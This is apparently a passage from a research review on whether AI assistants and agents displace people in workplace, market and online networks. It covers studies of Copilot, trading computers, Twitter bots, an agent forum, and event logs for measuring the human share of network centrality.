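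The popular explanation also fits the tool poorly, because the version of Copilot in the study completed code that a programmer had begun to write and had no chat function. Nobody could ask it a question as they would ask a colleague. It could still have prevented some questions by supplying code that worked. Records of individual activities give some support to this idea, since maintainers with free access uploaded more code directly and requested fewer reviews from others. These records come closer to measuring ties between people than average project size does.

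The effects on how people divided their work also shrank over time. Project management was down by as much as 27% in the third quarter after the launch, but by only about 8% late in the second year. GitHub reassessed who qualified for access after the first year, so the change may reflect differences in access as well as in habits. The study covers only public projects, and at least 45% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the user had no public activity. Some of the missing collaboration may have continued in private projects with other people.

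### Asking AI before asking a colleague

Surveys measure the displacement of colleagues by AI more directly, because researchers can ask people whom they turn to. Niederhoffer, Rapuano and colleagues surveyed more than a thousand desk workers in 20 industries for an October 2026 article in *Harvard Business Review*. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that trust and coordination were at least 20% lower where people asked AI instead of a teammate.

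The survey alone cannot show which came first. People who distrust their teammates have a good reason to ask AI instead, and an understaffed team may both coordinate badly and rely on AI because nobody has time to help. Respondents also must judge how much their own relationships have changed, and earlier comparisons of surveys with email showed how far such reports can differ from recorded contact.

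Experimental work makes it plausible that AI assistants replace some requests for help between colleagues. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that using language models for work tasks lowered people's intention to ask colleagues for help. According to the paper, an AI system is always available and doesn't judge the person asking. But people who intend to ask colleagues less often may not do so, particularly in a job where only one colleague knows the answer.

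AI can also supply some of what people used to get from colleagues in other departments. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, found that professionals who used AI produced balanced solutions whatever their background. They also reported more positive emotions, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues take as a sign that AI can fill part of a teammate's social role. Someone who can get a reasonable commercial view of a technical problem from AI has less need to call the sales department. If many people stop making such calls, a company loses the kind of ties Burt found among managers with good ideas.

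When people ask their colleagues fewer questions, they have fewer chances to learn who knows what, and their colleagues have fewer chances to learn what others are struggling with. Frank Nagle, a co-author of the GitHub study, told Eastwood that avoiding a colleague's advice can save time but also removes valuable human interaction.

### Why the findings differ

The studies use the word "collaboration" for very different things.

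| Study | What it measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchsenschuss and colleagues | Ties to colleagues | 3 months | More |
| Dillon and colleagues | Hours on email and in meetings | 6 months | Less email, no significant change in meetings |
| Counts and colleagues, as reported by Collab365 | Actions in communication software | 20 weeks | More among heavy users |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Average number of collaborators in public projects | 1 year | Fewer |
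| Niederhoffer and colleagues, as reported by Werdmuller | Trust and coordination, as workers described them | One survey | Lower where people asked AI instead |

Nearly all these results could be true of the same person. For example, an account manager who gets an AI assistant might spend less time on email because they skim summaries. They might also stop asking the colleague at the next desk how to fill in a form, and the two might drift apart a little. With the time saved, the manager could take on three more projects, each with a few new people, and send more messages than before. This person would have more contacts in a network survey, but would describe a loss if asked about that colleague.

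The kind of work probably matters as well. Sales and support staff serve customers together, so they usually need more colleagues when they take on more projects. According to HCL Review, the generalists in the European trial handled about 3.6 more projects each. An open-source developer, by contrast, can start a project alone, and much of the contact on GitHub consists of requests from strangers that maintainers would rather not receive. Maintainers may welcome a fall in such contact, and it is weak evidence of whether office workers will stop consulting one another.

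The tools differed too. GitHub Copilot in 2022 suggested the next lines of code, while the European firm's assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could look up a customer's history. An employee who finds an old project through such an assistant may also find the name of the colleague who ran it, and call them. Neither tool could complete a task of several hours on its own, as current AI agents can. An assistant that helps with part of a task may leave its user with more reasons to contact colleagues than an agent that completes the whole task.

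Most of these researchers had ties to companies that sell AI or workplace services. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, ran the largest trial, and its marketing staff recruited the participating firms. GitHub gave the developer study financial and administrative support, and some of the study's authors worked for GitHub or Microsoft. BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, employs several of the *Harvard Business Review* article's authors. These interests may have influenced which questions the researchers asked, but they don't explain why the findings conflict, because the GitHub-supported study reported the steepest fall in collaboration.

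### The assistant missing from the network

None of the networks in the studies above includes the AI assistant as a node. The studies measure whether people have more or less contact with one another, but not how much of what they learn from colleagues now reaches them through AI. Even a clear rise in contact between people can therefore occur while AI acts as an intermediary between them.

Suppose, for example, that the invented office installs its assistant and, over the same months, C gets to know F and B gets to know G.

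| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ties between people | 13 | 15 |
| Human share of betweenness, assistant left out | 100% | 100% |
| Human share of betweenness, assistant included | 100% | 54% |

A survey of the staff would show only the improvement in the first row. When the network includes the assistant, it accounts for nearly half of the betweenness. Without the new friendships, the human share would have fallen to 20%. A result like the European trial's could mean that people are strengthening their connections with each other just as they begin to depend on a route through the assistant.

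Researchers already have some of the data they would need to include an AI assistant in a workplace network. Dillon and colleagues recorded how often each worker used Copilot and how many different people each one emailed or met one to one before the trial. With such records, an analyst could draw an edge from each worker to the assistant and weight it by use. Telling what the assistant is passing on is harder, because it stands between two people when a worker asks it for a colleague's sales figures but may not when the worker asks it to fix a spreadsheet formula.

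*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) suggests a way to separate these uses. Researchers at Microsoft classified about 5.5 million sessions with the chat version of Copilot by what the user wanted and the kind of work involved. Requests for information could form one layer of the network, and requests for help with messages could form another. The first layer would contain most of the questions that a colleague might otherwise have answered, and the second would indicate where people might be sending text they had little part in writing.

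The study found that writing was the most common use and that activity was shifting from search towards content and communication. If that continues, AI's growing role in office communication may be mostly in messages sent under people's names. A network edge between a sender and the assistant would show that the sender had used it, but not whether they had changed the draft. The sessions were also anonymous, so nobody could link them to particular senders and recipients. To make that link, a company would have to monitor what its staff ask AI, which many of them would reasonably resent.

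### An agent with its own account

An AI agent that works for a whole team can appear in the records much as a colleague does. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, which Google employees developed and more than 20 teams at a large technology company used. The agent had its own account and used it to post in group chats, edit documents and work with the team's code. It could respond to requests or act unprompted, for example by reporting a software fault that people had mentioned in a chat.

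Over five months, people and Team Agent exchanged more than 41,000 messages. The agent wrote more than 11,000 of them, a little over a quarter, or around five a day for each team. An analyst could therefore use ordinary message logs to add the agent to a communication network and to see who wrote to it and whom it contacted privately. However, its private conversations did not influence what it said in the group.

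Some of the agent's functions would still be hard to detect from the network's edges. It could schedule a meeting when a chat suggested one was needed, summarise what a member had missed, and nudge people to take an argument out of the group chat. Each of these can change who talks to whom. If two colleagues settle a disagreement in a private meeting that the agent proposed, the calendar shows an edge between them, and the agent's part in creating it is easy to overlook. The summaries also let someone follow a discussion without speaking to anyone who took part.

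Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams. The agent struggled with the unwritten rules of teamwork, which disrupted some of the work. Users disagreed about what it was and how to treat it, and their acceptance of its initiative depended on how they thought it would affect their own control. Many felt that an agent should earn its autonomy step by step. People were still negotiating the agent's role, whereas the invented office drifted silently towards stage 3.

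They may also have found it unusually easy to object, because every member of a team had to consent before the agent joined, people could mark any message or document as off limits to it, and the team could remove it from the chat at any time. Some of the agent's developers co-wrote the paper, although a separate group of researchers chose the participants and analysed the interviews. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these reactions were, and Qadri and colleagues did not measure whether the agent changed how much teammates talked to each other.

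Each team had its own copy of the agent, with its own memory, so requests between teams still had a person on at least one end. If such agents begin to settle those requests among themselves, for example by agreeing on a deadline for two teams, the exchange would appear as an edge between two AI nodes because the agents have their own accounts. This would be bypass as defined here, and an ordinary message log could record it from the first day, unlike the effects of a private assistant.

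## Markets and online platforms where machines and people are told apart

Unlike most workplace logs, the records of some markets show whether a person or a computer entered each order, and researchers have tried to sort social media accounts in a similar way. With these labels, an analyst can calculate the network positions of people and machines separately and track them over time. These systems therefore come closest to a direct test of whether network measures can show people losing their place. But none of the results so far shows by itself that people lost influence over outcomes, partly because the labels identify who placed an order or posted a message, not necessarily who decided to do so.

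### Currency trades between people and computers

Between 2003 and 2007, banks did a large share of their euro, dollar and yen trading with one another on EBS, an electronic platform. Traders could type in their orders or, from late 2003, have an approved computer send them, and EBS recorded which method they used. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) used these records to study how the arrival of computers changed the market.

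Every trade has a maker, who posts a price, and a taker, who accepts it. By the end of 2007, nearly 60% of euro-dollar trading had a computer on at least one side, and 10% to 15% had computers on both. People therefore still filled roughly two-thirds of the maker and taker roles. In the smaller euro-yen market, about 80% of trading involved a computer.

To see whether computers dealt with each other more or less than one would expect, Chaboud and colleagues compared the trades with random matching, which serves as their null model. Let *HC* be the volume of trades with a human maker and a computer taker, and name the other three kinds in the same way. Then

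*R* = (*HC* / *CC*) / (*HH* / *CH*)

The first ratio is the amount computers take from people divided by the amount they take from other computers, and the second is the same ratio for human takers. If matching is random, the two are equal and *R* is 1, however many computers there are. This holds, for example, when people make up 70% of the makers and 70% of the takers.

| | Random matching (*R* = 1) | *R* = 1.7 |
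|---|---|---|
| People with people | 49% | 47% |
| People with computers | 42% | 46% |
| Computers with computers | 9% | 7% |

The average daily *R* was about 1.7 for euros and dollars, 1.8 for dollars and yen, and 2.3 for euros and yen. In each market it was above 1 on at least 98% of the days for which it could be calculated. Computers thus traded with each other less than they would have under random matching. Hammond and colleagues warn of the opposite pattern, in which AI systems come to interact preferentially with each other.

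*R* is not evidence about whom traders preferred to deal with, because EBS treated all orders alike and traders learned who was on the other side only after a trade. Chaboud and colleagues think many of the computers were following similar strategies, which would reduce trading between them because two programs that are both trying to buy euros at the same moment cannot trade with each other. The researchers add that other explanations are possible. When *R* is above 1, people also trade with each other less than expected, so similar strategies among people could produce the same figure.

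*R* is also undefined when no computer trades with another, because *CC* is then zero. This is the main reason *R* has no value about 72% of the time in the one-minute data for euros and dollars. If the same ratio were used to monitor AI agents, most of the gaps would fall in the early months of adoption, when a warning would be most useful.

Computers took over one kind of currency trading. The exchange rates between dollars, euros and yen are sometimes slightly out of line, so a trader can profit by changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars. In 2003 and 2004, a trader could make at least 0.01% this way during about one second in 200. By 2007 it was about one second in 3,000. According to the statistical models, computers caused some of this fall, mostly by accepting prices that slower traders had posted. People who lived off these gaps presumably lost that income,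 but prices also became more consistent. A falling human share of this activity is therefore weak evidence of harm.

### Who moved the price

Markets have an advantage over offices for this kind of research because the outcome is a price, which the platform records every second and an analyst can compare with each group's trades. An earlier draft of *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2012) reported that trades initiated by people explained more of the variation in exchange rates than trades initiated by computers. The share of variation explained is closer to a measure of influence than anything calculated from the pattern of trades, and the result suggests that people still moved prices more than machines did. It deserves limited weight, however, because the abstracts of later versions omit it.

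The draft also describes 16 August 2007, when trading volume would have been a poor guide to influence. The yen rose sharply against the dollar around 6 a.m. and again around noon, New York time. People initiated far more trading than computers in those periods, but their purchases and sales of dollars almost cancelled out, while computers as a group were net sellers of dollars.

A group's share of trading volume can differ widely from its share of net trading. In an invented example, people initiate purchases of 52 and sales of 48, while computers initiate purchases of 10 and sales of 40. People account for two-thirds of the volume, but their net purchases are only 4, while the computers' net sales are 30. Chaboud and colleagues measure the computers' share of net trading by dividing the computers' net trading by the sum of both groups' net trading, ignoring signs, which gives 88% in this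 example.

Even the 88% would not mean that machines had decided to sell. Market participants at the time blamed the episode on hedge funds and banks that were closing large bets against the yen, and similar jumps had happened before EBS allowed computer trading. Hedge funds could use EBS only through a computer, so a fund manager who decided to sell dollars appears in the data as a machine. Chaboud and colleagues believe, from conversations with people in the market, that about half of the computer trading came from hedge funds and similar firms. Some of the banks' programs were likewise used only to carry out large orders at a good price. The label correctly records how an order reached the market, but it overstates the machines' part in the decisions by an unknown amount.

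### Networks of futures traders

The currency data give totals for each kind of trade in each minute and do not identify individual traders, so they can't be used to calculate betweenness. *Trading networks* (Adamic, Brunetti and colleagues, 2017) uses records of more than 7.2 million trades from August 2009 in a popular futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The records identify the 31,585 accounts that traded, but the fields the paper lists do not include whether a person or a program placed each order.

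Adamic and colleagues cut the month into 12,032 networks of 600 consecutive trades, each of which took about 41 seconds on average. An edge runs from the seller to the buyer. They then described each network with a few numbers:

- centralisation, which is far from zero when one buyer or one seller dominates;
- assortativity, which they calculated from the numbers of partners that the two sides of each trade had;
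- clustering, the share of connected threesomes in which all three traders dealt with each other;
- the share of traders in the largest group whose members can all reach one another along the direction of the edges.

The study used Granger causality tests to check whether past values of the network measures improved predictions of market conditions. Changes in the networks came before changes in trading volume, the time between trades and several measures of how easily traders could buy or sell. Taken as a whole, volume and the time between trades did not predict the network measures. Prediction worked in both directions for price changes and volatility.

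This is some of the best evidence that a network's shape can provide information earlier than more familiar indicators. But the warning is short, since the tests used the twelve preceding networks, which cover about eight minutes. A relation that holds over minutes in a futures market may not hold over months in a ministry.

Adamic and colleagues also rewired the networks at random, keeping each trader's number of purchases and sales. This removed almost all of the correlations with market conditions and the predictions, which suggests that who traded with whom mattered. It is hard to see how that could matter for centralisation, which depends only on the numbers that the rewiring is meant to preserve. They also simulated traders with no memory or strategy. The simulation produced similar correlations at any one moment, but the network measures no longer predicted much, so the predictions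 in the real data probably reflect how traders respond to events.

An exchange that kept both the account and the human-or-computer label could calculate the human share of any centrality measure every 41 seconds. But the exchange matches orders anonymously by price and time, so an edge between two traders does not mean that either chose the other. People who stop trading with each other in such a market have not lost a relationship, though they could lose their effect on the price, which an analyst can study without a network.

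### Two studies of bots on Twitter

Twitter's public data did not label automated accounts, or bots, so researchers had to infer which accounts were bots. Two studies that did this seem to contradict each other.

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, collected messages about the Yellow Vests protests in France and the 2017 referendum on Catalan independence. About 880,000 accounts took part in the first conversation and 630,000 in the second. A classifier labelled about four in ten accounts as bots. They measured an account's centrality by how often other users retweeted it. To judge whether a group's total was unusual, they shuffled the labels among the accounts many times and recalculated the total each time.

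Accounts that Twitter had verified as being of public interest received many more retweets than expected from shuffled labels, and ordinary human accounts received fewer. Bots sent more retweets than expected. With followers and activity held constant, bots were only slightly more central than people.

The paper compares two sets of accounts that behaved like bots, though its title is easily misread as comparing machines with people. The verified accounts in this comparison belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures, and the classifier had found that they also behaved like bots. The human group included verified accounts that did not. One set of bot-like accounts was more central than the other, and both attracted more attention than ordinary people. A monitor that counted every bot-like account as a machine would include a newspaper's account, even if its editors chose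 every story and used software only to post them.

In *Bot stamina*, Schuchard, Crooks and colleagues (2019) examined 28.6 million tweets from about 5 million accounts in three conversations from 2016, about the US presidential primaries, the conflict in Ukraine and censorship in Turkey. They labelled 0.29% of the accounts as bots, but these bots held 36% of the top fifty places by eigenvector centrality in the US conversation and 30% in the Ukrainian one. In the Turkish conversation, no bot kept a high rank.

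### Why the results differ

The two studies used very different detectors. Schuchard and colleagues used DeBot, a service that looks for accounts with more than forty matching actions in a given period. DeBot is rarely wrong when it labels an account a bot, but it had checked only some accounts, and the study counted all the rest as human. One account counted as human in the US conversation posted 45,542 tweets in 28 days, an average of more than one a minute. The study counted the news site The Hill as a bot but CNN and the Associated Press as human, probably because DeBot had not checked those two.

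The share of accounts labelled as bots changes what a high ranking means. In the US conversation, bots were 0.2% of accounts, so 36% of the top places is about 175 times their share. If they had been 40% of accounts, 36% would be slightly less than their share. (A detector that labelled so many accounts would also have labelled more of the top fifty.)

The comparison groups also differ. Schuchard and colleagues compared bots with everyone else, so they had no separate category for verified accounts. González-Bailón and De Domenico found that verified accounts, less than 1% of the total, were the ones that stood out.

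The third difference is the measure used. The number of retweets an account receives measures how much attention it gets, while the number it sends measures only how active it is. DeBot's bots posted an average of 264 tweets each in the US conversation, compared with 6.5 for other accounts, which helps explain why many ranked high by retweets sent. They also ranked high by eigenvector centrality, but Schuchard and colleagues note that an analyst who looked only at degree and PageRank (a relative of eigenvector centrality) would have missed their prominence. The top-fifty rankings also describe only a few exceptional accounts, whereas the other study compared whole groups.

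| | Schuchard and colleagues | González-Bailón and De Domenico |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts labelled as bots | 0.29% | about 40% |
| Compared with | all other accounts | people, and verified accounts that behave like bots |
| Measure | places at the top of six centrality rankings | retweets received |
| Result for bots | far above their share in two of three conversations | below verified accounts, slightly above people |

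Other detectors give different results. Stella, Cristoforetti and De Domenico (2019), in *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events*, labelled 13.4% of users as bots and found that 46% of interactions ran from people to bots. In the three conversations from 2016, by contrast, 85% to 95% of retweets were between accounts classed as human. *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter* scored accounts from 0 to 1 on how likely they were to be automated. During Iran's 2021 presidential election, the most retweeted 1% of accounts in the two opposing camps averaged 0.81 and 0.78.

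The Iranian result does not prove that machines held the central positions, because popular accounts may post so often and so regularly that a detector classifies them as bots. The label then depends partly on the same activity that makes an account central, so label and centrality will be correlated even if a person runs every account. EBS avoided this problem by recording how each order arrived instead of guessing from what the order looked like.

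Raw counts can also mislead by making it look as if bots have distorted people's view of the news. González-Bailón and De Domenico found that some news outlets ranked much higher on Twitter than their web readership would suggest, and that these outlets had more bots retweeting them. The association disappeared when they divided the number of bots by the total number of accounts retweeting each outlet. The outlets had more retweeters of every kind, and people outnumbered bots for most of these outlets.

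None of these studies measured whether bots changed anyone's mind. González-Bailón and De Domenico say this would require surveying the same people over time and combining the results with their Twitter data. They cite one such study, of a Russian influence campaign, which found no detectable change in users' attitudes or behaviour. All this work also predates today's language models. A bot that mostly retweets others may be central without being persuasive, but a current AI system can write its own arguments and answer replies.

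### A forum for AI agents

Moltbook's rules allow only AI agents to post, which would seem to make detection unnecessary. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed a snapshot from about five days after the forum opened in January 2026. Each edge in its network runs from a commenter to the post's author, or from a replier to the comment's author. The network contains 448,238 interactions among agents that wrote or responded to English-language posts.

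The network is sparse. A few hubs receive much of the attention, and agents seldom reply to those who write to them. The median post had two comments, while one post had 20,209. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of all upvotes, which was more unequal than in the human communities used for comparison.

An analyst cannot safely conclude from hubs and one-way attention alone that a network's members are AI agents. Reciprocity was also very low in the French and Catalan conversations on Twitter, and Li and colleagues cite two studies that found activity and popularity on Moltbook were distributed much as they are in human communities.

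The choice of edges affects the results as much here as elsewhere. Price and colleagues linked accounts that posted in the same sub-forum, and the ten highest degrees in their network were almost equal. One reason may be that a single sub-forum, "general", held 70% of the English-language posts that Li and colleagues examined. Everyone who posts there has an edge to everyone else who does, so degree hardly separates the active accounts. The inequality reappears when edges are based on who commented on or replied to whom.

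Moltbook's network has no human nodes, so the human share of any centrality measure is always zero and can't show whether agents are bypassing people. To measure that, an analyst would need a record of what people did for one another before agents took over those tasks. For example, if programmers used to answer each other's questions on a human forum and their agents now exchange the answers on Moltbook, the change would appear only in a network that covers both forums.

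Payments between agents would be a clearer case of bypass, because a payment completes a transaction. About 18% of the posts that Li and colleagues classified were about digital tokens, trading and markets, and agents wrote of setting up marketplaces where they could hire one another. These posts show only what agents write about, and some describe hopes, such as being the first agent to pay its own server bills. A study of the payment network would have to use the transfers themselves and establish who controls each account, because a payment between two agents may carry out what their owners have already agreed.

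The same doubt applies to what the agents post. Li and colleagues describe people as observers of Moltbook, but several of the posts they quote mention an owner. One newly arrived agent wrote that finding out how the others were doing was the "first thing my human asked me to do". Another asked for upvotes to help its owner find a girlfriend. Agents may invent these remarks, so the posts don't establish how often people steer their agents. If owners do dictate posts, they have influence without appearing in the network, which is the reverse of nominal presence. The public dataset contains posts, comments and agents' profiles but not owners' instructions, so a post an owner dictated looks the same as one on a subject the agent chose.

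## Records for building the networks, and what they leave out

An analyst who wants to know whether AI is bypassing a bank's staff needs records of the bank's messages, payments and decisions. The bank keeps these in separate systems, and the same AI agent may appear under its own name in one, under an employee's account in another, and not at all in a third.

| Record | Who holds it | What an edge is | Whether AI appears as a node | What is missing |
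|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, chat and calendar metadata | Employer | A message or meeting | Only if it has its own account | Speech, private accounts, who wrote the text |
| AI usage logs | AI provider, sometimes the employer | A person's request to an assistant | Yes | What the person did with the answer |
| Bank transfers and tax records | Banks, tax authorities | A payment or sale | No, only the account's owner | Who or what agreed the deal |
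| Trading orders | Exchange or platform | A trade | Sometimes, through a label | Who decided to trade |
| Supervisors' registers of technology contracts | Financial firms and supervisors | A contract | Only the supplier | How much the firm uses the product |
| Workflow and approval logs | Employer | Work passing from one step to the next | Only if it has its own user name | Unlogged steps, whether anyone read the file |
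| AI agents' traces | The company that runs the agents | A call to a tool or another agent | Yes | Most of the people involved |

### What each kind of record shows

A private assistant's usage log records that an engineer asked a question, but not that the answer later went into an email to a colleague. To connect the log to the email, an analyst needs matching user names in both systems and usually the text as well. Email also mixes important messages with trivial ones. Van der Aalst, Reijers and Song (2005) note in *Discovering Social Networks from Event Logs* that it is difficult but crucial to separate messages about a loan decision from messages that schedule a meeting.

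Payment records are more complete, but they name the owner of an account, not the agent that used it. If two firms' AI purchasing agents agree on a price without involving anyone, the bank records a transfer between the firms, as it would if two people had negotiated. Tax authorities collect similar data on sales between firms for value-added tax (VAT). *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) describes such records from Ecuador, Belgium and Hungary as high in quality but hard to access, and the records stop at the national border. Commercial databases cover more countries but are expensive and often limited to large listed companies.

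Trade networks also change a great deal without AI. In VAT data, around 55% of the links between firms and 25% to 30% of the firms turn over from one year to the next. An analyst would have to separate AI's effect from this normal turnover.

The main source for decisions is the event log of a workflow system, the software that moves a claim or an application from one step to the next. Each entry records the case, the step and who performed it. Some organisations without such a system have an equivalent. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026), for example, treats the history in a software project's version control and issue tracker as an event log.

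Companies that run AI agents can also keep traces, which record each call an agent makes to a language model or to a tool such as a database. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods capture these individual calls well but interactions between agents less consistently. Traces therefore record a network's nodes better than its edges. For example, separate logs of two agents' actions don't establish that one instructed the other. Only some methods record permissions, which would show whether anyone had authorised an action.

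Workflow logs describe people well but AI agents badly, and agent traces have the opposite weakness. In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard format for event logs treats whoever performs a step as a passive executor. They converted agent traces into that format, with separate entries for starting an agent, calling a tool and passing a task to another agent. In their test, 18 practitioners placed orders with a simulated coffee shop run by four agents. The log showed the order agent passing 191 tasks to the inventory agent and 66 to the customer service agent, and the inventory agent passing 180 to the agent that made the drinks. All these edges run between AI systems, because the only people in the process were the customers. To see people losing their place in a process, an analyst would need a log that follows a case through both human tasks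 and agent decisions, which Vu and colleagues leave for future work.

### Handover of work

Process mining is the analysis of event logs to find out how an organisation actually works. Van der Aalst and colleagues use it to build a network from what they call handover of work. When one performer's step directly follows another's in the same case, an edge runs from the earlier performer to the later one. Its weight is the number of times this happens, divided by the number of direct successions in the log. *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* (2025) uses the count without dividing it. Van der Aalst and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 cases, mostly invoices, at a Dutch public works department with about 1,000 civil servants.

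Suppose a loan file goes through five steps. A clerk registers the application, a checker verifies the documents, an analyst rates the risk, a reviewer approves the loan and a payments officer pays it out. Then an AI agent takes over the checking and the rating. The network built from the log depends on how the log records those two steps.

| How the log records the two AI steps | Handovers in each file | Handovers between people | Human share of betweenness |
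|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the agent) | clerk → checker → analyst → reviewer → payments | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Under one agent's name | clerk → agent → agent → reviewer → payments | 1 of 4 | 50% |
| Under two agents' names | clerk → agent 1 → agent 2 → reviewer → payments | 1 of 4 | 30% |
| Under the checker's and analyst's names | clerk → checker → analyst → reviewer → payments | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Not at all | clerk → reviewer → payments | 2 of 2 | 100% |

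If the agent works through employees' accounts, the network is the same as it was before the agent was installed. If the log omits the agent's steps, it shows a handover from the clerk to the reviewer that never took place. Van der Aalst and colleagues warn that events can go missing when another system handles a step, and a new agent may well be such a system.

They also define a version that counts indirect handovers, giving them less weight the more steps they span. If each additional step halves the weight, the link from the clerk to the reviewer, three steps apart, counts a quarter as much as a direct handover. That link has the same weight before and after the agent arrives, although the clerk's information now reaches the reviewer only through AI. Counting only direct handovers is therefore better for detecting intermediation.

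Two steps can also appear one after the other in a log when neither depends on the other. If an agent rates the risk while a person is still checking the documents, the order of the entries depends only on who finishes first. Van der Aalst and colleagues correct for this by counting a handover only where one step depends on the other, but the analyst must know the process or infer it from the log.

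Two other measures from van der Aalst and colleagues may suit AI better. The first counts how often one performer acts between two steps taken by another, which may indicate subcontracting. It would detect a reviewer opening a file, having an agent summarise it and then approving it, provided the log records the summary as a step. The second uses entries in which one performer reassigns work to another, which they regard as explicit power relations. If agents began to assign more work to people than people assign to agents, a simple count of these entries would show it.

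### What counts as one AI node

An analyst can give a node to each model, to each deployment (an agent as installed for a particular purpose) or to each session. In the loan example, suppose the bank processes 100 files and the agent opens a new session for each. If every session is a node, each connects the clerk to the reviewer for only one file, while the reviewer connects all 100 sessions to the payments officer. The human share of betweenness is then 98%, compared with 50% when the deployment is a single node, even though the work is the same. With more files, the share would get closer to 100%.

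Giving each model a single node causes the opposite error. If the loans desk and the complaints desk have separate agents that run on the same model, merging them into one node creates a path between the desks that carries no information. But separate nodes hide the weaknesses the agents share, which matters more if many agents run on a few similar models, as Hammond and colleagues expect.

Deployments are the natural nodes for studying who passes work to whom, and models are the natural nodes for studying which agents might fail together. Sessions are useful for tracing a particular mistake. An analyst can merge sessions into deployments later but cannot separate agents that the log never distinguished. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends giving each instance of an agent its own identifier, even when the instances are otherwise identical.

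An assistant that acts for a person is harder to place in the network. Suppose two managers' assistants agree on a delivery date. If each assistant counts as part of its owner, the network has an edge between two people. If the assistants have their own nodes, the path runs from manager to assistant to assistant to manager, and the human share of betweenness is zero. Merging the nodes is fairer if the managers set the terms, and separating them is fairer if the managers only learned the date afterwards. A log that keeps the nodes separate but records each assistant's owner lets the analyst calculate both versions. To choose between them, the analyst also needs to know what the owners authorised, which many agent logs don't record.

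### Time windows and weights

If the loan agent starts work halfway through a three-month window, 62.5% of the handovers are between people over the whole window, although the figure was 100% in the first half and 25% in the second. Unweighted betweenness changes more abruptly. A single file handled by the agent lowers the human share of betweenness from 100% to 78%, because the route from clerk to reviewer is shorter through the agent than through the checker and analyst. A threshold can remove rare edges, but it might also remove the first signs of change.

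Shorter windows separate the periods better but contain less data. Van der Aalst and colleagues give the example of two people who often work together but whose collaboration is missing from the data because one was on sabbatical during collection. Using a window as long as a full business cycle, and calculating the measures separately before and after the agent's arrival, avoids most of this problem.

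Weights are more contentious. Suppose an employee receives ten messages of 12 words each from a colleague and one answer of 900 words from an assistant. The assistant accounts for 9% of the messages but 88% of the words. Counting messages gives a long report the same weight as a "thanks", while counting words gives more weight to verbose senders, and AI systems are very verbose.

Tokens, the pieces of text AI companies count to measure usage, are an even worse guide. In the coffee shop, the agents' language model took in about 20 times as many tokens as it produced. A weight based on total tokens would mostly reflect how much text the software fed to the model.

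Handover counts don't depend on length, because each file passes from one desk to the next once, however long the accompanying note. But like message counts, they treat routine and important work alike. Until researchers can measure how much people use what they receive, the safest course is to calculate the result with several weights and trust only conclusions that hold under all of them.

### Registers of suppliers and identifiers for agents

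Researchers who studied bots on Twitter had to guess which accounts were automated. Registers and identifiers could replace some of that guesswork with recorded labels.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they also intend to analyse the registers together with firms' reports of major incidents. That could show how failures spread, since almost a third of major incidents began with third parties, according to the *2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026) from the three European supervisory authorities for finance (ESAs).

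The supervisors' list of critical suppliers so far includes no specialist AI developer. The 19 suppliers they named in November 2025 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected AI developers to qualify in future, but gave no timetable.

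The registers are better suited to measuring dependence than influence because they don't show how much anyone uses a product. A supplier's name may not reveal whether a contract involves AI, since a contract with Microsoft could be for storage or for an AI assistant. Many banks also get AI through another software company, and the model's developer then appears only if someone traces the supply chain that far.

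An identifier attached to the agent would be more useful for the other networks. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that such schemes were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. Papers from 2026 are still proposing designs:

- *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would link a permanent identifier to the agent's model version and configuration, and name a person accountable for it. An analyst could then group agents by model or by owner.
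- *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would link the agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority.
- *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers identifiers that cryptography makes unique without a central issuer, and describes how to combine one agent's identities from different domains. An analyst would need this to follow an agent from a chat log to a payment record.

The EU already requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that this registration does not cover how a system behaves in use and probably leaves out most agents.

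If only some agents were registered and analysts counted every account without an AI identifier as a person, they would overstate the human share. Even complete registration would only show that an agent took part, and would miss AI text that people send under their own names.

### Firm networks rebuilt by a language model

When nobody will share transaction records, researchers can try to rebuild a network from public text. Köse and colleagues did this for the semiconductor industry. They started with 170 million archived pages from semiconductor firms' websites, from 2015 to 2025, and kept those that linked to another firm in the industry. They then used the language model GPT-4o-mini to determine whether each page described a supply relation, a partnership or ownership, and the direction of that relation. The resulting network links more than 1,300 firms.

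Köse and colleagues first checked the model against pages that people had labelled. When the model reported a relation, it was right 88% of the time, and it found 70% of the pages that described one. Its instructions were to report nothing when the text was ambiguous, so it missed relations more often than it reported false ones. The 70% counts only pages that described a relation, however, and most business relations never appear on a website. Firms average 30 to 50 links in VAT data, and Köse and colleagues accept that their network contains only a small part of the full one.

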